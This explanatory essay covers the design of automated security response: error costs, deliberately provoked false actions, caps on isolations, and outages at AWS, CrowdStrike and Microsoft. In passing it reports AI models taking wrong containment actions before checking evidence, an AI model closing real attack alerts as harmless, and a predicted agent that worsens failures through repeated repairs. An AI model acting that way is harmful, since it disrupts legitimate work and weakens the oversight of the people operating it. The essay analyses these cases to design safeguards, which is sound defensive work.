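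Researchers train and test software agents that defend whole networks, and some penalize the agents for disruption. In CAGE 2, a simulated network, an agent loses 0.1 points for every turn that an attacker controls a user's computer, 1 point for a server and 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The agent also loses 1 point for restoring any machine, according to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025). If we ignore any spread to servers, an agent that is 50% sure that a user's computer is under attack should therefore restore it only if an attacker would otherwise control it for more than 20 turns.

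*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 37 virtual machines running real operating systems, with simulated employees doing ordinary work. An automated attacker had two hours, and the defender could shut machines down or cut them off from other parts of the network. A simple agent that acted on every alert blocked the attacker but disrupted a great deal of legitimate work. One agent that had learned by trial and error stopped the attack with less total harm. Five people with experience reading security logs kept total harm lowest, because they were better at recognising false alarms.

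Canale compared the speed of automatic containment with its mistakes, using an AI model to judge the alerts.

| | A person reviews every alert | The AI model acts when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by people per day | 76 | 6 |

The AI model took 16 containment actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer's emergency work. It also contained fewer attacks, because it closed some alerts about real attacks as harmless and no person saw them again. A company could avoid this loss by letting the model contain threats but not close alerts.

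Only two in 16 containments were mistaken, partly because the simulation contained dozens of attacks a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and the harmless activity stayed the same, the model would still make about two mistaken containments a day but only one correct one a week, and its precision would drop from 88% to about 7%.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four AI models on simulated incidents in which they could isolate computers, block websites and reset accounts. The models found the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of the incidents. The best model took slightly fewer than half of its actions before looking at trustworthy evidence about the target, and the other three took more than half of theirs before doing so. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be more restrained. Every test contained a real attack,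 so the results don't show how often the models would act when there is none.

The way a test scores mistakes can encourage the wrong behaviour. *SIR-Bench* penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, on the grounds that a false alarm "wastes analyst time but causes no direct security harm". This is reasonable for a system that only advises people, but not for one that can disconnect a server. Barnes penalises wrong actions but not a failure to contain the attack. An engineer choosing an agent for automatic response needs a test that penalises both.

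### When someone provokes the response

An adversary may also cause a false action on purpose. Many systems lock an account after several failed logins to protect it from password guessing, but a stranger may be able to lock the owner out by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. Barnes expects adversaries to plant misleading evidence so that AI defenders contain the wrong target.

Past false alarm rates don't predict how often false alarms will happen when an adversary triggers them deliberately. Suppose software wrongly locks one account in 10,000 each day. A particular payroll clerk could expect to be locked out about once in 27 years, probably on a day when it did little harm. An adversary who wants to stop the payroll would target that clerk on the day the payroll is due, so the probability of a lockout that day could rise from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty. The average harm from past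 false alarms doesn't predict the harm from this one either, because the adversary picks the moment when a lockout does the most damage.

Signals that are normally independent may also stop being so, since one adversary can try to influence several at once. An action that is quick to undo can still do harm if it keeps recurring, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX. If the help desk unlocks the account in five minutes, the adversary can trigger another lock.

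Several limits reduce the danger:

- The software can require evidence that an outsider can't produce alone. Anyone may be able to cause failed logins, but unusual activity after a successful login is harder to fake.
- It can restrict the source of the suspicious activity instead of its target. For example, it could slow down logins from unfamiliar devices while the clerk's usual laptop keeps working. This is less effective if an attacker already controls the laptop.
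- Restrictions can expire automatically, and the user can have another way to prove who she is.
- The software can alert a person when it restricts the same user repeatedly or when its responses suddenly become more frequent.

A company should also estimate what a false action would cost if an adversary chose the worst target and time, and use that figure instead of the historical average. If that cost is unacceptable, the software should ask for confirmation or use a milder response, even if it has never made a mistake.

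## How can the damage from one wrong action be limited?

An adversary or a faulty rule can make security software repeat a mistake. If an update causes a detection rule to misidentify a common program as ransomware, the software may take only minutes to isolate every laptop that runs the program. An analyst could release any one of those laptops in time, but perhaps not all of them.

### How many mistakes can a team undo?

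Suppose releasing a laptop takes five minutes, four analysts are available, and employees can manage without their laptops for two hours. The number of laptops the team can release in that time is:

analysts × tolerable outage / time per release = 4 × 120 / 5 = 96

After 96 isolations, the software should therefore stop and ask for confirmation. If it isolated a 97th laptop and every isolation was a mistake, someone would be offline for more than two hours and might miss a deadline. The team could reverse any one isolation, but it wouldn't have time to reverse all 97.

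The total harm grows roughly with the square of the number of laptops, because each one has to wait for those ahead of it. With 96 laptops, the average wait is about an hour and the total is about 100 hours. With 960, the average is about ten hours and the total is about 9,600 hours.

The earlier cost comparison put a mistaken isolation at $200, for four hours offline at $50 an hour. If a faulty rule isolated 10,000 laptops at once, four analysts working without a break would need almost nine days to release them. The mistake would cost about $52 million, compared with $2 million at $200 per laptop. A cap of 96 laptops would hold the cost to about $5,000.

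An average error rate doesn't show this danger. If each of the 10,000 laptops has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being isolated by mistake each day, the analysts will have about one laptop to release per day. A common-cause failure, in which one rule isolates all 10,000 at once every 27 years, produces the same average.

The figure of 96 also assumes that everything goes well. The next table shows how quickly it falls.

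| Circumstances | Laptops released within two hours |
|---|---|
| Four analysts start at once, five minutes per laptop | 96 |
| Nobody notices the mistake for 30 minutes | 72 |
| One laptop in ten takes 30 minutes because someone has to reach it | 64 |
| Both of these problems | 48 |
| Both problems, with one analyst on duty | 12 |

A company should calculate the cap for its weakest shift, although a longer outage may be tolerable at night. It should also leave out of that calculation any analysts it would need to handle a real attack.

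### How a cap can fail

A cap per period can let through twice the intended number. If the count resets every two hours, the software could isolate 96 laptops just before the reset and another 96 just after it. Capping the number of devices isolated at the same time avoids this. The cap should cover all tools that can isolate devices together, because three tools with separate caps of 96 could isolate 288. Servers should count for more than laptops, since 96 servers may support the whole company.

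A cap also limits the response to a real attack. If ransomware reaches a 97th laptop, the software has to wait for an answer while the damage continues. An adversary could also use up the cap first by provoking 96 false isolations. One remedy is a smaller cap for each detection rule, such as 20 isolations before an analyst has checked any of them. A faulty rule would then stop early while the others kept working.

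When the software reaches the cap, it should send one confirmation request for the whole group, showing which rule was responsible and what the devices have in common. Ninety-six separate requests would risk approval fatigue, and an analyst reviewing laptops one at a time might not notice that they all run the same backup program.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and databases to other companies. In October 2025 its automation deleted a record that was in use, which led to an outage of more than 14 hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

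The DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia relied on DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program regularly wrote plans listing which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. On the night of 19 October, they got in each other's way:

1. One copy fell far behind while applying an old plan.
2. Another copy applied the newest plan and began deleting very old ones.
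3. The slow copy replaced the newest plan with its old one. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but only once, before the delay.
4. The other copy deleted the old plan, which was now live, and every address for the service disappeared.

The automation could not repair the record, so engineers repaired it by hand. They restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the wider outage lasted almost 12 more hours.

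One reason was that automated systems also have limited capacity to recover. While the database was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its registration of many of them. It then tried to register them all again, but there were so many that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually restored the system by restricting new requests and restarting its computers a few at a time.

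Later that morning, new servers came into service before their network settings arrived. They failed automatic health checks even though the underlying machines were healthy, so the software took capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off these automatic removals at 9:36.

The software had no cap on how much capacity it could remove. AWS said it would add one for each load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. The first failure needed a different limit, because deleting one record was enough to cause it.

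### Protected assets

A list of protected assets names what automation may not touch, or may touch only with confirmation. The live DNS plan should have been protected, but a fixed list wouldn't have helped because the live plan changed all the time. The clean-up program needed to check, at the moment of deletion, whether a plan was in use.

Lists of servers also go out of date, though more slowly. A company may protect its payroll server but forget the obscure machine that checks that server's passwords. The company can look for such gaps in a drill, by disconnecting the machines linked to a protected service and seeing what stops working.

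Sometimes a group of machines needs protection even though no single machine in it does. If a company has two login servers, the software could safely isolate either one but not both. A rule such as "always leave one login server connected" covers this case if the software rechecks it before each isolation. But two tools that check at the same moment could still each isolate a different server.

Attackers may seek out machines that the software can't isolate, so a server exempt from isolation still needs some defence, such as the partial restrictions that Defender uses.

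### CrowdStrike and staged release

In a staged release, engineers make a change on a small group of machines and watch the results before extending it to more. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to its customers' Windows computers without staging it, and the update crashed computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC as part of regular operations, to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

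CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch involving a type of detection rule that the company introduced in February. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Testing didn't reveal the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, as did the first rules that customers received.

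The July update contained the first rule that required a particular value for the 21st input, so the program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20. Because part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic validator checked rules before release, but it was also written for 21 inputs, so it approved the update.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which did little for computers that had already crashed. Someone had to start each one in safe mode, a limited version of Windows, and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire reported. Administrators had to do this by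 hand on every machine unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

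A staged release would probably have limited the failure to the first group. Computers crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of event the rule examined, so CrowdStrike would have seen the problem soon. A failure limited to a first group of 8,500 computers would have done a thousandth of the damage.

CrowdStrike now tries each new rule on a small group, then on larger groups, and collects data at each stage before continuing. It can roll the rule back if problems appear. Customers can choose where and when they receive these updates. CrowdStrike also corrected the number of inputs and made the program check the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar mistake in a rule should no longer crash the computer.

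### When a small trial is not enough

A trial can miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. On 12 November 2026, an outage of Microsoft 365 cut many customers off from email and other services for almost a day. Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*, reports that the defect had been on Microsoft's network servers since July. Microsoft had tested the software mostly on older hardware, but the defect was more likely to appear on newer servers under particular workloads. The first group of machines in a trial should therefore include every important type, and the trial should include a busy period.

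Staged release also takes time, which may be scarce when the change is a security fix. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says that staff can't always fully test every update because there are so many and attackers can exploit known flaws. AI models have greatly increased the number of flaws that companies know about. A spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to outages that week at several banks and in a National Security Agency communications system.

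Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found that most failures in the period of those outages appeared unrelated. There had been three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five, so they don't show that patching has made the internet less reliable overall.

Whether to hold a trial, like whether to ask for confirmation, depends on whether acting immediately or waiting has the higher expected cost. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and an urgent fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing all of them, at a cost of $2,000 per computer. Skipping a one-hour trial then has an expected cost of $20,000. If attackers would break into one in 10,000 unfixed computers during that hour, and each break-in would cost $50,000, the trial has an expected cost of $50,000 and the company should skip it. If they would break into one in a million, the trial has an expected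 cost of $500 and the company should hold it. A company that could not survive 10,000 crashed computers might hold the trial in both cases.

### The shortcuts that Defender deleted

Unlike CrowdStrike's update, which stopped computers but left their files in place, faulty updates to Microsoft Defender on 13 January 2023 deleted files while the computers kept running. Defender had a rule to block certain actions by macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. The updates made the rule match harmless files, mainly Windows shortcuts, and Defender deleted them. The programs themselves remained, but their icons disappeared from the start menu and taskbar.

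Correcting the rule did not restore the deleted shortcuts. In *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, Microsoft's Woodgate (2023) told customers to install the corrected update and then run a recovery script. The script could recreate start menu links for only "a significant sub-set" of the affected programs. It worked from a list of programs that administrators could extend. Later versions also recovered shortcuts from any shadow copies (snapshots) that Windows had saved earlier. Microsoft was still improving the script ten days after the deletions.

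Quarantine would have made recovery more reliable. Security software stops a quarantined file from running but keeps it, along with the information needed to restore it. After a deletion, someone has to find another copy or make a replacement. Administrators quoted in *Latest Defender Update KB2267602 Bug Deletes Shortcuts* reported that the shortcuts were not in Defender's quarantine and that its restore command didn't work. These were early reports from individual users, but they fit with the fact that Microsoft had to write a separate script.

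If the file is malicious, quarantine stops it from running just as deletion does. Deletion also saves storage and prevents anyone from restoring the file by mistake, but the software could get both benefits by deleting quarantined files after 30 days. Quarantine still interrupts work, so it needs a cap as well. If Defender had quarantined the shortcuts, employees would still have lost their icons until an administrator restored them.

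Customers lost their shortcuts only if they had set the rule to block rather than audit. But testing the rule in audit mode for months before switching it to block would not have protected a company, because the fault arrived later in a routine update. CrowdStrike's faulty file was also a routine update to software that had already passed its tests. Staged release therefore needs to cover new data for existing rules as well as new programs.

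### Automatic expiry

If every isolation ends automatically after two hours, analysts have fewer to undo. But a faulty rule that is still running will isolate the same laptops again. To prevent this, someone has to switch off the rule before the isolations expire, or the software has to require confirmation before isolating a device again for the same reason.

The timer should run on the device rather than on a central server, because an isolated device that can't reach the server may never be released. In a real attack, a shared expiry time could reconnect many infected laptops at once. Staggering the expiry times would let the analysts examine the laptops in order.

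Expiry can also set off other automation. During the AWS outage, login credentials expired on some servers that run Redshift, a service for analysing data, so Redshift's automation tried to replace the servers. AWS could not start new ones at the time, and the half-finished replacements left some customers unable to use their data until early on 21 October, more than a day after engineers repaired the original fault.

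### Automatic halt

An automatic halt stops further actions when measurements get worse. For isolation, the measurements could be the number of devices going offline, failed logins or help desk calls.

When servers stopped responding in the Microsoft 365 outage, the automation redirected their traffic to healthy servers, a step that is easy to reverse and usually helps. The extra load triggered the same defect there, and without a halt, the failure spread to about 80% of the servers. Halting the redirection after the first few receiving servers failed might have left some customers without service but kept the rest connected.

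Microsoft's engineers could not simply return to the old software because the defect was months old. Waiting traffic often overwhelmed servers again after the engineers restarted them. They eventually released the repair in stages, taking groups of servers offline, repairing them and gradually returning them to service.

A halt can fail to trigger if the software counts only error messages, because a crashed computer can't report that it has crashed. Silence from a device that should be reporting has to count as a failure. The group that received the change must also be measured separately. CrowdStrike says the number of its sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the crash of a first group of 0.1% would have been hard to notice in the overall total.

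A real attack also makes these measurements worse. If devices go offline because ransomware is destroying them, halting the response helps the attacker. When the system halts, it should therefore block new automatic actions, leave existing isolations in place and call an analyst immediately.

AI agents that repair systems may need a limit on failed attempts too. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that an agent will one day meet a problem it can't solve and make it worse by repeatedly trying. People would then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, perhaps while the agent was still making more. With little effort, a company can require the agent to stop after, say, two failed repairs, and give staff a way to withdraw its permissions without its cooperation.

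### A recovery route that still works

All these limits depend on people being able to reach the controls. During the AWS outage, some customers could not sign in to the management console, and customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours. The support site switched to another region as designed, but a system that held account information then returned invalid responses, which blocked legitimate users. The site could bypass that system if it didn't respond, but not if it responded incorrectly. A drill that only switches systems off would miss this kind of failure.

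Security tools can fail along with the systems they protect. Kelly (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 outage* that Defender was among the services customers could not reach. A company that had isolated a healthy server that day might have been unable to release it from the Defender console. A company's emergency account and any disk recovery keys should therefore not depend on Microsoft 365.

In another outage, in October 2025, Microsoft restored access to the controls early. A faulty configuration had spread through Azure Front Door, a network service that directs traffic to websites and that the management portal also used. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, Microsoft blocked further configuration changes and moved the portal off the failed service at 17:26 UTC. Fourteen minutes later, it began restoring the last configuration known to work, in phases.
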